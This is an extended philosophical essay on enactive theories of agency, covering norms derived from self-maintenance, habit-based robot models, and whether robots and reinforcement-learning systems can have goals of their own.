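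This answers much of the all-or-nothing objection, since a cell can fail by its own standard, slightly or badly, and then recover. But norm-following, as defined here, is a weaker condition than adaptivity, because it depends on what the behaviour brings about and not on whether the system detects that it is in trouble. The definition also leaves part of Barrett's question open. No change is required inside the viable region, so by the field's standard a well-fed cell that swims to richer water does no better than one that stays put.

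### Norms that survival does not explain

Many goals are not tied to staying alive. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda gives the examples of an animal trying to catch an insect and a body trying to cool itself slightly. The animal survives if either attempt fails. Fulda concludes that enactive and related accounts are wrong to define goals as whatever keeps the system in existence.

Both of Fulda's examples can be answered by recognizing that a norm can serve survival indirectly and that an animal can be worse off without being dead. Missing one insect makes no difference to an animal's survival, but an animal that never caught any would starve. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for indirect links of this kind, and their idea of a precarious region covers animals that are worse off but still alive.

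The account that derives an organism's norms from its self-maintenance does not deal with Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn and die. A salmon that stayed at sea would live longer but would have failed by any ordinary biological standard. Weber and Varela deny that they mean survival for its own sake, and quote Jonas's remark that the question is not duration as such but "duration of what?" In their view, an organism keeps up a particular form of life. But any description of the salmon's form of life has to include spawning, which contributes to the next generation and not to the salmon's own upkeep. The standard then comes partly from the species, so the individual's self-maintenance no longer explains it.

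Human norms are even further from survival. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that other self-sustaining patterns, both psychological and cultural, might generate these norms in the way that metabolism generates norms. Habits are the main candidate. If this is right, metabolism is one of several sources of norms, which is more plausible than deriving norms such as etiquette from metabolic needs.

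### From "persists" to "ought"

Barandiaran and colleagues say that because an organism is precarious, there is something it "ought to do", for itself, to go on existing. Strictly, precariousness implies only that the organism must keep its metabolism running if it is to continue. A candle flame must likewise keep melting wax to go on burning, but few people would say that it ought to.

Removing the "if" requires the further premise that continuing is worth something to the organism. Weber and Varela take this premise from Jonas, who wrote that life says "Yes!" to itself and, by wishing to continue, declares itself a value. That would be enough if bacteria had wishes, but without them Jonas's claim only describes their persistence in approving terms, which would not persuade a sceptic such as Maturana. Barrett asks whether Weber and Varela have brought genuine purpose back into biology or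 only found a more sophisticated way of explaining why organisms seem to have it.

Fulda finds a different fault in the same step. A goal requires whatever would achieve it in the circumstances. If a cheetah is chasing a gazelle that jumps left, the cheetah has to turn left, and had the gazelle jumped right, the cheetah would have turned right. Self-maintenance accounts instead explain an activity by what it causes, for example that a bacterium's swimming feeds the metabolism that keeps it swimming. Even if true, this doesn't tell us what the bacterium would have done had the sugar been somewhere else, and Fulda holds that an explanation by goals has to.

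A rival account, which Fulda associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, defines a goal by this flexibility, as a state that a system tends to reach across many different conditions by drawing on different responses from its repertoire. But a guided missile also does this. Fulda counts missiles as purposive but denies them agency because their goals come from a designer. However, flexible behaviour alone does not reveal where a goal came from. He proposes using both accounts, first identifying agency by how a system behaves, much as physicists identify viscosity by how a liquid flows, and then using self-maintaining organisation to explain what makes the behaviour physically possible. That seems sensible, though the organisational account is still needed to distinguish a bacterium from a missile.

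Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, doubts that any litmus test can separate goals a system generates from goals imposed on it. The textbook bacterium's swimming mechanism is a sensor, a motor and a probabilistic link between them, and a designer could have built it. Cummins is right that this mechanism alone won't settle the matter. But we can also ask what happens to the rest of a system when its behaviour stops achieving anything. The bacterium may starve and decay, whereas a missile's parts remain sound. An investigator can check this, though it takes longer than a litmus test.

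Defenders can also give up the unconditional "ought". The 2009 definition only requires that an interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system, and a normative field supplies such a standard. Adaptivity then separates the bacterium from the candle flame, because the bacterium changes what it does when its supplies fall. On this modest reading, the step from persisting to having a norm is sound, but it establishes only a standard of success. It does not imply that anyone, including the bacterium, has a reason to care whether the bacterium meets that standard.

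### Organisms that depend on one another

Cummins calls the lone bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient the "central myth" of the enactive approach, a simplified story that structures its discussions. Real bacteria are more complex, more social and more closely tied to their surroundings. Many live packed together in biofilms, where substances released by one cell can feed or poison its neighbours, so a map of one cell's viable region would have to include the other cells.

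Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, support this point with research on metabolism and on the microbes that live in and on larger organisms. They think this research favours symbiosis and *heteronomy*, meaning dependence on others, over self-production, autonomy and operational closure, and they conclude that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory. Humans, for example, depend partly on gut bacteria. The bacteria ferment fibre that we can't digest, and the lining of the colon gets much of its energy from the products.

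Enactivists had already rejected the idea that an individual is self-sufficient. Weber and Varela wrote that no individuality can be "isolated and folded into itself", and the 2009 definition does not require self-sufficiency either. These replies work if other organisms only supply what the individual needs, as a wheat field supplies a baker. They are less adequate if the other organisms are among the mutually sustaining processes that define the individual.

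Varela's treatment of lichen suggests another reply, which is to treat the person and the microbes as one operationally closed system, whose norms would belong to the whole. But each microbe still maintains itself and has its own limit of viability, so its norms can conflict with those of the larger system. A gut bacterium that harms its host by multiplying succeeds by its own norms but not by the larger system's. Both sets of norms arise from self-maintenance, so self-maintenance can't determine which should prevail.

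## Habits as a basis for agency without metabolism

Engineers have found it very hard to build a machine that produces and repairs its own body. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, credit Di Paolo with a way around this difficulty. In 2003 he proposed robots whose behaviour would sustain itself, whatever their bodies were made of. Such a robot would not be alive, but it could acquire "a way of life", meaning habits. The 2009 definition allows for agency of this kind.

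Suppose a woman cycles to work. Each ride makes the next more likely, because she learns the quiet streets and stops thinking about the bus. The habit produces the rides that sustain it, so if a broken leg keeps her off the bicycle for six months, she may never go back to it. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) adopts a similar definition from Barandiaran's 2008 work, in which a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving whose stability is coupled to the stability of the mechanisms that generate it. Autonomy at this level is called sensorimotor autonomy. A way of behaving is at risk, and the woman may be perfectly healthy without it.

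Habits can also support one another. Cycling to work gives the woman a reason to keep her bicycle in repair, a sound bicycle makes weekend rides possible, and the weekend rides keep her fit enough for the hill on the way to work. *Sensorimotor agency*, a chapter in a 2017 book by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran, proposes that a network of such habits can satisfy the conditions of agency, provided the habits are precarious and stabilise one another. It observes that animals with rich behaviour pursue many interests beyond survival, so their biological well-being can't explain everything they do. It concludes that an agent's acts make it the individual it is. A puncture would then be bad for the cyclist's way of life even though it does her body no harm.

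Enactivists were slow to take up the idea that habits could be a basis for agency without metabolism. *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) partly blames a tendency to equate autonomy with autopoiesis, which ties autonomy to the making of cells.

### A robot that wears paths in its own behaviour

Egbert and Barandiaran compare their model to a trail across a meadow. Walkers wear down the grass, the bare ground attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back if people stop using the trail. In the model, an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium" takes the place of the grass. "Deformable" means that behaviour changes it, and "iterant" means that repeated behaviour strengthens the paths already there.

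The paths do not run through physical space. At any moment the robot's sensors and motors each have a value, and together these values make up its sensorimotor state. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a state of two numbers, which we can draw as a point in a square once each has been scaled to run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves and the light on its sensor changes, the point traces a path. Along this path the program stores records called nodes, each with three parts:

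```
position p    the sensorimotor state the robot was in
velocity v    how fast, and in what direction, that state was changing
weight w      the present strength of the record, starting at 0
```

The program adds a node only where the existing nodes are sparse or weak, so a robot that keeps to a well-worn path adds few. From then on the weight changes by a simple rule, in which *r* is the distance between the node and the robot's present state:

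```
dw/dt = −1 + 10·d,    where d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000·r²))
```

The −1 is a steady decay, and the other term is reinforcement. When the robot is exactly at the node, *d* is 1 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. At a distance of 0.05 the weight rises by about 0.5, at 0.06 it falls by about 0.5, and at 0.1 reinforcement is practically zero. A node therefore keeps its weight only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time very close by. If the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time, a node whose weight began at 0 falls to about 15 per cent of its original strength.

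A node begins to affect the motors ten time-units after its creation. It makes the motors change as they were changing when the program recorded the node, and it pulls the robot's state towards the node's position, so that a robot knocked off a familiar path tends to drift back. (The 2014 paper's formula for this pull mistakenly subtracted a number from a vector, which Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) corrected in *Corrigendum*.) The program averages these effects over all the active nodes, giving more weight to strong, close ones. Without the ten-unit delay, the newest nodes would dominate the average, and the robot would mostly continue its current behaviour instead of returning to earlier behaviour.

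A repeated pattern can now maintain itself. The nodes along a path steer the robot back along it, and the robot's return strengthens those nodes and adds new ones where they have weakened. Egbert and Barandiaran stress that the habit includes the movement as well as the nodes, and that it depends on a body and surroundings that allow the movement.

Egbert and Barandiaran first tested the medium on a robot that could only move forwards and backwards along a line with a light on it. For 20 time-units, an outside controller drove the robot back and forth on one side of the light. When the medium took over, the robot kept moving in nearly the same way, and it soon resumed the same oscillation after being moved back to its starting point. A second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. They trained it to approach a light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it, and then repeatedly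 placed it at random locations. It kept both the behaviour and the style for longer than the nodes created in training would have stayed effective without reinforcement.

The third experiment is the most relevant to agency because it involved no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the medium with 5,000 nodes placed along 100 random paths, then released the robot from a series of random positions. It settled into a handful of repeated movements, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one, the robot circled the light along a square path with rounded corners. With other random sets of starting nodes, robots had habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits also led to their own end. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until a different set of nodes began to control its movement.

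The robot settled into a square circuit that nobody had specified and the program did not reward, which is an advance on robots trained to maximize a score. But some habits were bound to appear, because the medium was built to strengthen whatever the robot repeats. The informative part is which habits last, and that depends on the robot's body, its existing habits and the light.

### How far a habit meets the 2009 definition

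Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the three conditions to such a simulation. He argued that certain structures in it qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that improve their own viability. The 2014 paper had left the adaptivity of habits for later work. If Egbert is right, these structures meet the individuality condition and a good part of the normativity condition.

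It is less certain what kind of adaptation this is. Egbert examined it by comparing it with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis, one that depends on metabolism and one that doesn't. A habit's recovery from a disturbance is clearly regulation by the habit's own norm only if it depends on the habit's condition, so that a weakening habit changes the robot's behaviour in a way that restores the habit. But the pull towards familiar states could instead correct the robot's course whatever the habit's condition, much as a bacterium with fixed sensors swims towards a useless chemical.

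Interactional asymmetry is the most doubtful of the three conditions. The habit would have to change the terms on which it interacts with its environment. But the habit already includes the robot's movements and relies on the pattern of light they produce, so its environment is mainly the lamp, the arena and the robot's other habits. A robot that turns when the light gets stronger is only completing a loop of sensing and moving, which Barandiaran and colleagues consider too little for agency. Changes in the nodes alter that loop, so there is a case for asymmetry, but these changes are also part of how the habit normally works. Here too, whether the habit meets the condition depends on what the modeller treats as a parameter.

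Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for agency, and suggest that agency may need an ecology of habits that regulate one another. They compare a habit to the convection cells that form in a heated layer of liquid and vanish when the heat is removed. Barandiaran has since argued that such simple patterns hardly have an organisation, because each is a single global pattern whose only function is to maintain itself. By that reasoning, a single habit is not enough for agency.

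In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and end meaningfully, either because it has succeeded or because the agent has good grounds to give up. A lone habit would also struggle to meet this standard. The 2014 robot handles disturbances well, but a robot that circles a lamp indefinitely never finishes. The model is therefore much stronger evidence that a habit can sustain itself than that a network of habits can be an agent. It contains several habits that limit one another, but nobody has shown that they form a closed network in which each needs the rest.

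### The proposal to ground values in habits

Kiverstein and colleagues want to use sensorimotor autonomy to solve an old problem in artificial intelligence. A machine that stores many facts has to determine which ones matter now, and it can't search through all of them every time something changes. An organism seems to avoid this problem because it has needs, which make what it perceives more or less relevant. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that self-sustaining patterns of behaviour could give a robot values and goals, much as metabolism gives them to a living thing.

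They look for the mathematics in the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this principle, organisms keep themselves within the limited range of states expected of their kind by minimising free energy, which roughly measures how badly events fit those expectations. Active inference means choosing actions that minimise free energy over time.

The mathematics of active inference fits many things that nobody would call agents. Two pendulums swinging in time can be described as inferring each other's states, and so can a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions based on expected future free energy, and so can change how they relate to their surroundings. Their example is a simulated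 bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues (2020) that learned to swim towards food this way.

Two objections to the free energy principle come from within enactivism. The first is that living things have histories, in which embryos develop, caterpillars turn into butterflies and people acquire skills, whereas a system described by the principle retains no trace of its past whenever it returns to its steady state. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2021) raised the second, that the mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical, which would exclude the asymmetry that agency requires.

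In reply, Kiverstein and colleagues propose that adaptive active inference might describe systems that keep approaching stable patterns without settling into any of them, and that such systems would carry their history with them. As far as they know, nobody has yet built the models. The 2014 medium already has a history, since what the robot did long ago affects which habits it can form now, so it is unclear what free energy would add. If a programmer specifies which states a robot is to expect, the programmer has also supplied the standard it acts by, just as when a robot is trained to maximize a score. The proposal still has to show how habits could set those expectations.

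### Whether programmed decay is real precariousness

Egbert and Barandiaran chose the −1 in the rule for weights, just as a programmer chose the decay rate of the links in the simulated cell of 1974. They acknowledge that there is "no thermodynamics in the model". They claim only that its habits resemble physical systems that need a constant flow of energy, because a habit persists only if it is repeated.

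A habit has one advantage over the simulated cell. If the same program ran in a physical robot, the robot would circle a real lamp. An observer could see this pattern without interpreting the computer's memory as a grid, and holding the wheels still would stop it.

A bacterium decays unless it works to hold itself together, but the robot's nodes fade only because the processor works to make them fade. If we switch it off, every weight stays the same, and a copy on a disk would still contain the nodes ten years later. This difference isn't decisive, because a packet of dried yeast also keeps for a long time while doing next to nothing. Perhaps we should ask only what happens while the system is running.

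Even then, the nodes are less fragile than the word "decay" implies, because the program averages their effects and a node's influence depends on its strength relative to its neighbours. If all the nodes in one region have faded equally, a robot that wanders back will move much as it used to. The old habit is lost only when fresher nodes outweigh it. Egbert and Barandiaran say that every pattern would eventually cease to exist without re-enactment, and this may well be true in a robot that is always doing something else. But the robot loses an unused habit through competition from newer nodes, whereas a cell without food dies even if it has no competitors.

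Human habits may be similar. Some lapse within months, but people can still ride a bicycle after decades without riding one. So the robot's habits are precarious in a limited sense, because a pattern can be replaced if the robot stops repeating it while running. That is enough for a model of how habits form, but it is weak support for saying that the robot has something to lose, since the robot is in as good a condition after replacing one habit with another as it was before.

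### Bad habits

If norms come from self-maintenance, a self-maintaining habit should have norms whether or not it benefits anyone. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that habits can harm their host, and that they can compete with or support one another. They describe older research on rats that had learned routes to several sources of water. When the rats were short of salt, they still took the most familiar route instead of the one to the saltiest water. Taking the familiar route was a success by the habit's norms but a mistake by those of the rat's body.

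A smoker's morning cigarette has the same structure. It sustains the habit of smoking, so a missed cigarette is a failure by the habit's standard. That standard doesn't show that the smoker *ought* to light up, and it would be odd to conclude that she contains a small agent that wants her to. It is better to look for norms in the network of habits. Barandiaran and Rama locate error in what the schemes of a network presuppose about one another, so a habit can be bad because it undermines what the others depend on. Smoking is bad for someone who also runs every morning, because it takes away the breath that running requires.

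A smoker's other habits can make smoking count as bad for her only if they conflict with it. Suppose she gave up running years ago and now smokes over coffee, on a daily break, with a group of friends who all meet outside the same door. These habits support one another, so smoking is a success by the network's own standard. We can still say that it is bad for her, because it damages her lungs. Her metabolism supplies a second standard, by which a whole way of life can turn out badly.

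The robot has no such second standard. If its habits fit together, nothing about the robot makes them bad, even if they are useless to its owner or it often drives into a wall. Egbert and Barandiaran were working on one remedy, linking habits to an essential variable such as blood sugar, partly to study how people with diabetes acquire unhealthy habits and might change them. In a robot, though, blood sugar would be a number whose limits a programmer had set. Habits may well explain norms that metabolism can't, such as the cyclist's concern about punctures, but without a metabolism they provide norms only for keeping up whatever the robot already does.

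### A person and a device as one agent

Tomczyk applies sensorimotor autonomy to a different kind of case, where only part of the system has a metabolism. She asks whether a person together with a device, or a group of people, can be an autonomous agent, and leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment. She can't rely on Davidson's account of action, because a person together with a device has no beliefs or intentions beyond the person's, so she uses the three conditions for agency proposed in 2009.

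Tomczyk concludes that such combined systems can meet all three conditions, even though they are not alive *as such*, because the people in them produce and maintain themselves. She also draws on the enactive view that a person's sense of self arises through interacting with things and other people, sometimes so closely that we can't separate the inner part of the process from the outer.

A blind man who has walked with a white cane for years sweeps it, feels the kerb through it and adjusts his step. Each outing maintains this skill. If habits extend beyond the skin, as Egbert and Barandiaran hold, this one extends to the tip of the cane. The man and the cane together arguably form the system that finds the kerb.

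It is harder to show that the man and his cane form one *agent*. The man would still be an agent if he lost the cane. The cane would remain a stick and wouldn't run down without him, so it seems to be something his habit uses, as the bacterium uses sugar, rather than one of the processes that sustain one another. A device that adjusted itself to its user and stopped working properly without him would be a stronger candidate for part of a joint agent, and the same question may arise for people who do much of their writing with a language model. But if the living partner supplies the self-maintenance, as Tomczyk says, the agency of the pair is no evidence that the device has any agency of its own.

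At the end of her paper, Tomczyk goes further and suggests that agency could arise from processes other than those responsible for biological life. She adds that if anyone ever creates an autonomous artificial system, it will function just as a living organism does without being biologically alive. This is consistent with the 2009 definition, but her human-machine cases can't support it because each includes a human.

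## Robots and learning systems measured by enactive criteria

Unlike a blind man using a cane, who has a metabolism, a robot working alone has only what its builders gave it. In the 2000s, several enactive writers asked what more the builders would have to supply, and turned the conditions for agency into requirements that an engineer could try to meet.

### Bodies that do not depend on behaviour

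Moreno and Etxeberria's *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005) begins with the simplest organisms. These organisms move through the same kinds of chemical change by which they make their own parts, so the distinction between building themselves and acting on their surroundings is only conceptual. Some groups that grew larger and relied on moving about developed a specialised system for sensing and moving. The system's activity is no longer part of metabolism, but metabolism still has to build and maintain the system. For example, nerve impulses do not digest food, but the brain cells that carry them start to die within minutes without oxygen.

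A robot's controller is a specialised system that drives its motors roughly as a nervous system drives muscles, but neither the controller nor the motors depend on the robot's actions to build or repair them. Its circuits will be in as good condition after a day of driving aimlessly as after a day of useful work.

Moreno and Etxeberria leave open whether anyone can build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency could rest on different organising principles. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, which might be synthetic. He considers the second idea more radical because it concerns what agency requires rather than how known organisms happen to achieve it.

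Jonas had made a similar comparison with a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo senses and moves, and its movements affect what it senses next, but it exists whether or not this loop is running, whereas an organism must stay active to exist. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) call the torpedo's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing", and they make the second a goal for robotics.

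### Two requirements for an enactive machine

Froese and Ziemke were writing for researchers in embodied AI. Since the late 1980s, this movement had built robots that relied on constant sensing and moving instead of a detailed internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks was its leading figure, and *The Embodied Mind* had cited his robots as an example of enactive AI. Froese and Ziemke agreed that such robots coped better with real surroundings than earlier machines had, but they held that a loop of sensing and moving is not enough to make anything matter to the robot.

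They also thought that engineers could not fix this by adding a component for motivation. One of their examples is a robot that Domenico Parisi gave two extra inputs, meant to encode hunger and thirst. These inputs change what the robot does, but it would have behaved in exactly the same way if Parisi had labelled the second one "low on paint". The label therefore reflects his intentions rather than any need of the robot's.

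Froese and Ziemke's first requirement is constitutive autonomy, their term for autonomy in the enactive sense, which includes precariousness. They consider it necessary for a system to have purposes of its own. The system must therefore be designed so that it can generate its own identity "at some level of description". They add this qualification because the same machine may look autonomous under one description but not under another.

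Their second requirement is adaptivity, which they take from Di Paolo and consider necessary for sense-making. Under the matching principle, the system must be able to regulate its sensing and moving in relation to a limit of viability. They do not claim that the two requirements together are sufficient for agency.

An example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart shows why Froese and Ziemke did not consider adaptivity sufficient. Bourgine and Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if it uses what it senses to trigger actions that satisfy a viability constraint, and they imagined a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. Under the proposed definition, the robot now stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to it. The edge is a less arbitrary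 limit because a fall could break the robot. But avoiding the edge only prevents damage and does nothing to renew the robot's parts.

The first principle is much harder to satisfy, and Froese and Ziemke call it the hard problem of enactive AI. They think engineers cannot assemble such an agent directly and would have to design conditions in which one forms and then maintains itself. They also think artificial evolution cannot produce such an agent from a machine that is not autonomous, because someone must first specify the individuals that the evolutionary algorithm scores. A system that maintained its whole organisation would have a practical advantage over an ordinary regulator, which keeps some quantity steady but remains exposed to damage, because it would also maintain the mechanism that does the regulating.

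Froese and Ziemke sorted the artificial systems of their time by how they exist and how they interact with their surroundings:

| | Exists whatever it does | Exists only through its own activity |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts very little | Expert systems, which answer questions from stored rules | Bourgine and Stewart's mathematical model of a cell that repairs its membrane |
| Senses and moves | Brooks's robots | Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell that moves |
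| Regulates how it senses and moves | Di Paolo's light-seeking robot | None |

Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki extended the 1974 model of a cell on a grid with rules that let its membrane shift. In a gradient of substrate, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the richer region, so the cell creeps towards the substrate. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a minimal model of a system having its own goal, because the movement comes from the same process that maintains the cell. The model does not fill the empty place in the table, because the cell can't adjust how it follows the gradient. Froese and Ziemke suggest letting the cell control how readily its membrane loses links, which affects its shape and therefore its speed.

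The right-hand column contains only models, and Froese and Ziemke do not claim that a model of an autonomous system is itself autonomous. They judged that none of the robots met the first requirement and that a few met the second in a weak form. Brooks had proposed starting with insect intelligence, but they thought even that was too ambitious until researchers understood bacteria better.

### A robot with its sensors swapped

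The light-seeking robot in the table is a simulation that Di Paolo published in 2000. The robot had to approach a light. After a while the light disappeared and another appeared some distance away, and this repeated until the trial ended. Di Paolo evolved the robot's controller, a network of artificial neurons, with an algorithm that scores many candidate controllers, keeps the better ones and varies them over many generations.

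The algorithm selected for controllers that brought the robot to the lights and kept their neurons' average firing rates neither too high nor too low. The neurons were homeostatic in the sense that whenever one left this range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so that a robot that had turned towards a light now turned away from it. Some of the robots recovered and went back to approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke explain the recovery as follows:

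> the robot turns away from the light → its neurons fire outside their range → the rule changes the connections → the changes go on until the firing rates return to the range → by then the robot is approaching lights again

The same mechanism coped with other disturbances the robots had never met while evolving. People also adapt, after a time, to goggles that distort their vision, which is hard to explain as something evolution specifically prepared them for. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) builds on the model and treats it as a minimal version of an experiment, reported by James Taylor in 1962, in which a person adapts to such goggles.

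The last step in the chain is the weak one because the rule that changes the connections makes no reference to lights and stops as soon as the neurons are back in their range. Recovery therefore depends on a link between keeping neurons steady and moving toward lights, which evolution happened to build into some controllers. Another controller could steady its neurons while still moving the robot away from every light. Froese and Ziemke think that engineers can strengthen this link but never fully remove the problem, because the range of firing rates is imposed from outside. In a cell, the link between behaviour and inner stability is not arbitrary in this way, since a starving cell can't survive for long by rearranging its insides.

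If an artificial neuron stays outside its range, the rule only keeps changing its connections, whereas a living nerve cell can die from too much stimulation. The robot therefore shares the limitation of Ashby's homeostat, which inspired it. In a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, Di Paolo denied that robots built around a loop of sensing and moving are "centers of concern" in the way animals are, and concluded that they can never be truly autonomous.

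The model is still informative about adaptivity. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that a mechanism that regulates an organism must be partly separate from the processes it regulates, which partly justifies studying it without the metabolism. The robot shows that a system can recover from a disturbance nobody anticipated, using a mechanism with no information about what went wrong.

### Who sets the standard in machine learning

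*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies the enactive criteria to current methods. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so the paper is partly an assessment of his own field. He and Rafiee separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the system or somebody else sets the criteria for success. The enactive definition suggests a further test of whether failure affects the system's own existence.

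Suppose engineers are building a kitchen robot to clear cups from a table. They might train its vision by supervised learning, giving it photographs that people have labelled "cup" or "not a cup". The labels are the only standard of correctness, so after training the robot cannot tell whether it has recognised a cup correctly unless someone supplies another label. Rafiee and Sutton make much the same criticism of language models. After training, the robot's mistakes also no longer change the numerical settings that determine its answers.

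The robot's arm may use feedback control, continually measuring its distance from a target position and reducing it. The system then does assess its own performance as it acts, and it measures how large the error is. But an engineer chose the target, and missing it affects only the arm's position.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a numerical score for what happens. If the robot earns one point for each cup that reaches the dishwasher, it learns by trial and error which movements bring the most points in the long run. It might learn to move a chair out of the way first, although that earns no points by itself. Rafiee and Sutton see this as an advance on feedback control, because the learner judges behaviour by its later consequences as well as by its current distance from a target.

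The reward function is still set by engineers, not by the robot. If they reversed it so that each cup in the dishwasher subtracted a point, the robot would learn to leave the cups where they were, and it would succeed by the new standard. The change would not harm its body or program, whereas an animal would die if its preferences were reversed so that it avoided food.

Formosa and colleagues give a similar reason for denying that current AI systems have genuine agency, which is that they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". This description is fair if it refers to the objective, but it would be misleading about the behaviour, since nobody programmed the robot to move the chair.

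A learning program can survive failure at a task that appears to put its existence at stake. In a standard exercise, a program has to balance a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. When the pole falls, the run ends, but the simulation then sets the pole upright and the program starts again with everything it has learned. The program can use the failed run to learn what to avoid, whereas a bacterium that dies can learn nothing from its death.

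Methods based on intrinsic motivation don't need a separate reward for each task. The kitchen robot might earn points for getting better at predicting how cups slide when it pushes them. It could then spend an afternoon pushing cups around the table without being told to, and pick up skills that prove useful later. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced another method in 2017, in which a learner that misses its goal learns from the result it reached as if that had been the goal. Rafiee and Sutton think such methods leave the standards of success less rigidly fixed in advance, but they conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". Somebody still decided that the kitchen robot should earn points for better predictions, and if it never improved, it would earn none but be otherwise unaffected.

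### Machines that monitor their own condition

A closer approach to the enactive criteria makes the robot's own condition part of what it is trying to control. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving artificial agents a counterpart to it. The agent tracks internal variables, such as its energy, its temperature or the strain on its motors, and each variable has a preferred range. Leaving that range lowers the reward:

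```
reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges
```

λ sets the weight of the internal cost relative to the task. The variables can also affect how the agent chooses its actions. When its condition worsens, for example, it may stick to actions that have worked well before or try a wider range, and both responses have parallels in animals.

Candia-Rivera distinguishes this from a fuel gauge that only displays a number. He sets four measurable requirements. The agent must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within limits despite disturbances, adjust its learning or decisions to how uncertain it is, and change its subgoals when its condition worsens. An agent that met these requirements would partly satisfy Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. A learner that considers future consequences could begin to act while its energy was still falling towards the limit.

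Candia-Rivera hopes the formula may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal trouble, just as the need to survive overrides an animal's other opportunities. Whether it does depends on the sizes of the reward, the penalty and λ. Suppose a delivery robot gets 8 points for a parcel and loses 1 point, multiplied by λ, for each percentage point its battery is below 20 per cent. With the battery at 10 per cent and λ at 0.5, delivering a parcel still earns 8 − 5 = 3 points. With λ at 2, it earns 8 − 20 = −12. The designer's choice of λ therefore determines how much internal trouble a given reward can outweigh, and unless the penalty is unlimited, a large enough reward will always outweigh it.

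Candia-Rivera says that the objectives of embodied AI are imposed by design and that talk of its purposes is "ultimately metaphorical". He does not claim that such machines have a stake in what happens to them. His requirements are meant to test how well an agent regulates itself, and they seem useful for that.

### The reply from evolution

Engineers can reply that organisms did not choose their goals either. Natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards sugar, much as Di Paolo's algorithm favoured controllers that reached the light. If an outside origin disqualifies the robot's goals, it should also disqualify the bacterium's. Froese and Ziemke report that mainstream biology similarly treats both animals and feedback devices as purposeful only in appearance, and explains an animal's apparent purposes by its evolutionary history.

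The enactive answer, which Froese and Ziemke take from Thompson, is that natural selection does not explain organised individuals, because Darwin's theory has to assume individuals that can already maintain themselves and reproduce. A bacterium that finds no sugar breaks down because its own reactions stop, and selection is the effect of many such failures, and of many successes, over generations. In Di Paolo's simulation, by contrast, the experimenter chose the scoring rule in advance, and the algorithm removed controllers only because they scored low.

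A mule illustrates the difference. Mules are almost always sterile, so hardly anything a mule does can be passed on to descendants, but it is still worse off without food. Similarly, if chemists assembled a working bacterium from scratch, it would have no evolutionary history but would still starve without nutrients.

This answer accounts for an organism's needs but not for how its behaviour came to match them, which was presumably through selection. The engineer is therefore right that a process outside the organism arranged part of its success. But the organism also has needs that would exist even if no process had fitted its behaviour to them, and the robot has none.

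If a bacterium's needs are its own whatever its ancestry, then having a designer can't by itself disqualify a machine, though enactivists do not always accept this. Soto argues partly from origins, holding that organisms are products of a long history of reproduction and that any agency a machine appears to have really belongs to the people who made it. Soto's other argument, that organisms must constantly make their own components and counteract decay, is stronger because it concerns what the system is like now. By the same reasoning, Froese and Ziemke go too far in ruling out direct design. If engineers built a machine by hand and it then maintained itself, its organisation would satisfy Froese and Ziemke's first requirement.

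### A battery level and a body that decays

Rafiee and Sutton end by asking what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent. They suggest it could mean maintaining the state of its battery, the integrity of its hardware, or the competence it has learned.

A battery level in a reward function is a number with a preferred range. If an engineer changes the range from 20–80 per cent to 5–10 per cent, the robot will learn to run nearly empty and will score well by the new standard. A real battery adds a limit that nobody can remove by rewriting the reward, because the robot stops when the charge reaches zero. The robot is still intact, though, and if someone recharges it a month later, it will carry on from where it was. A cell uses its energy to repair its parts and to control what crosses its membrane. If an active cell runs out of energy, it begins to break down, and after a while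 adding sugar will not restart it.

Hardware integrity looks more promising, since robots wear out. But much of the wear comes from use, so a robot rewarded only for sparing its joints would get the most reward by standing still. An organism's activity, by contrast, includes repairing its own body. For a robot's decay to count under enactive criteria, the robot would have to renew its parts through its own activity, including the parts that do the renewing.

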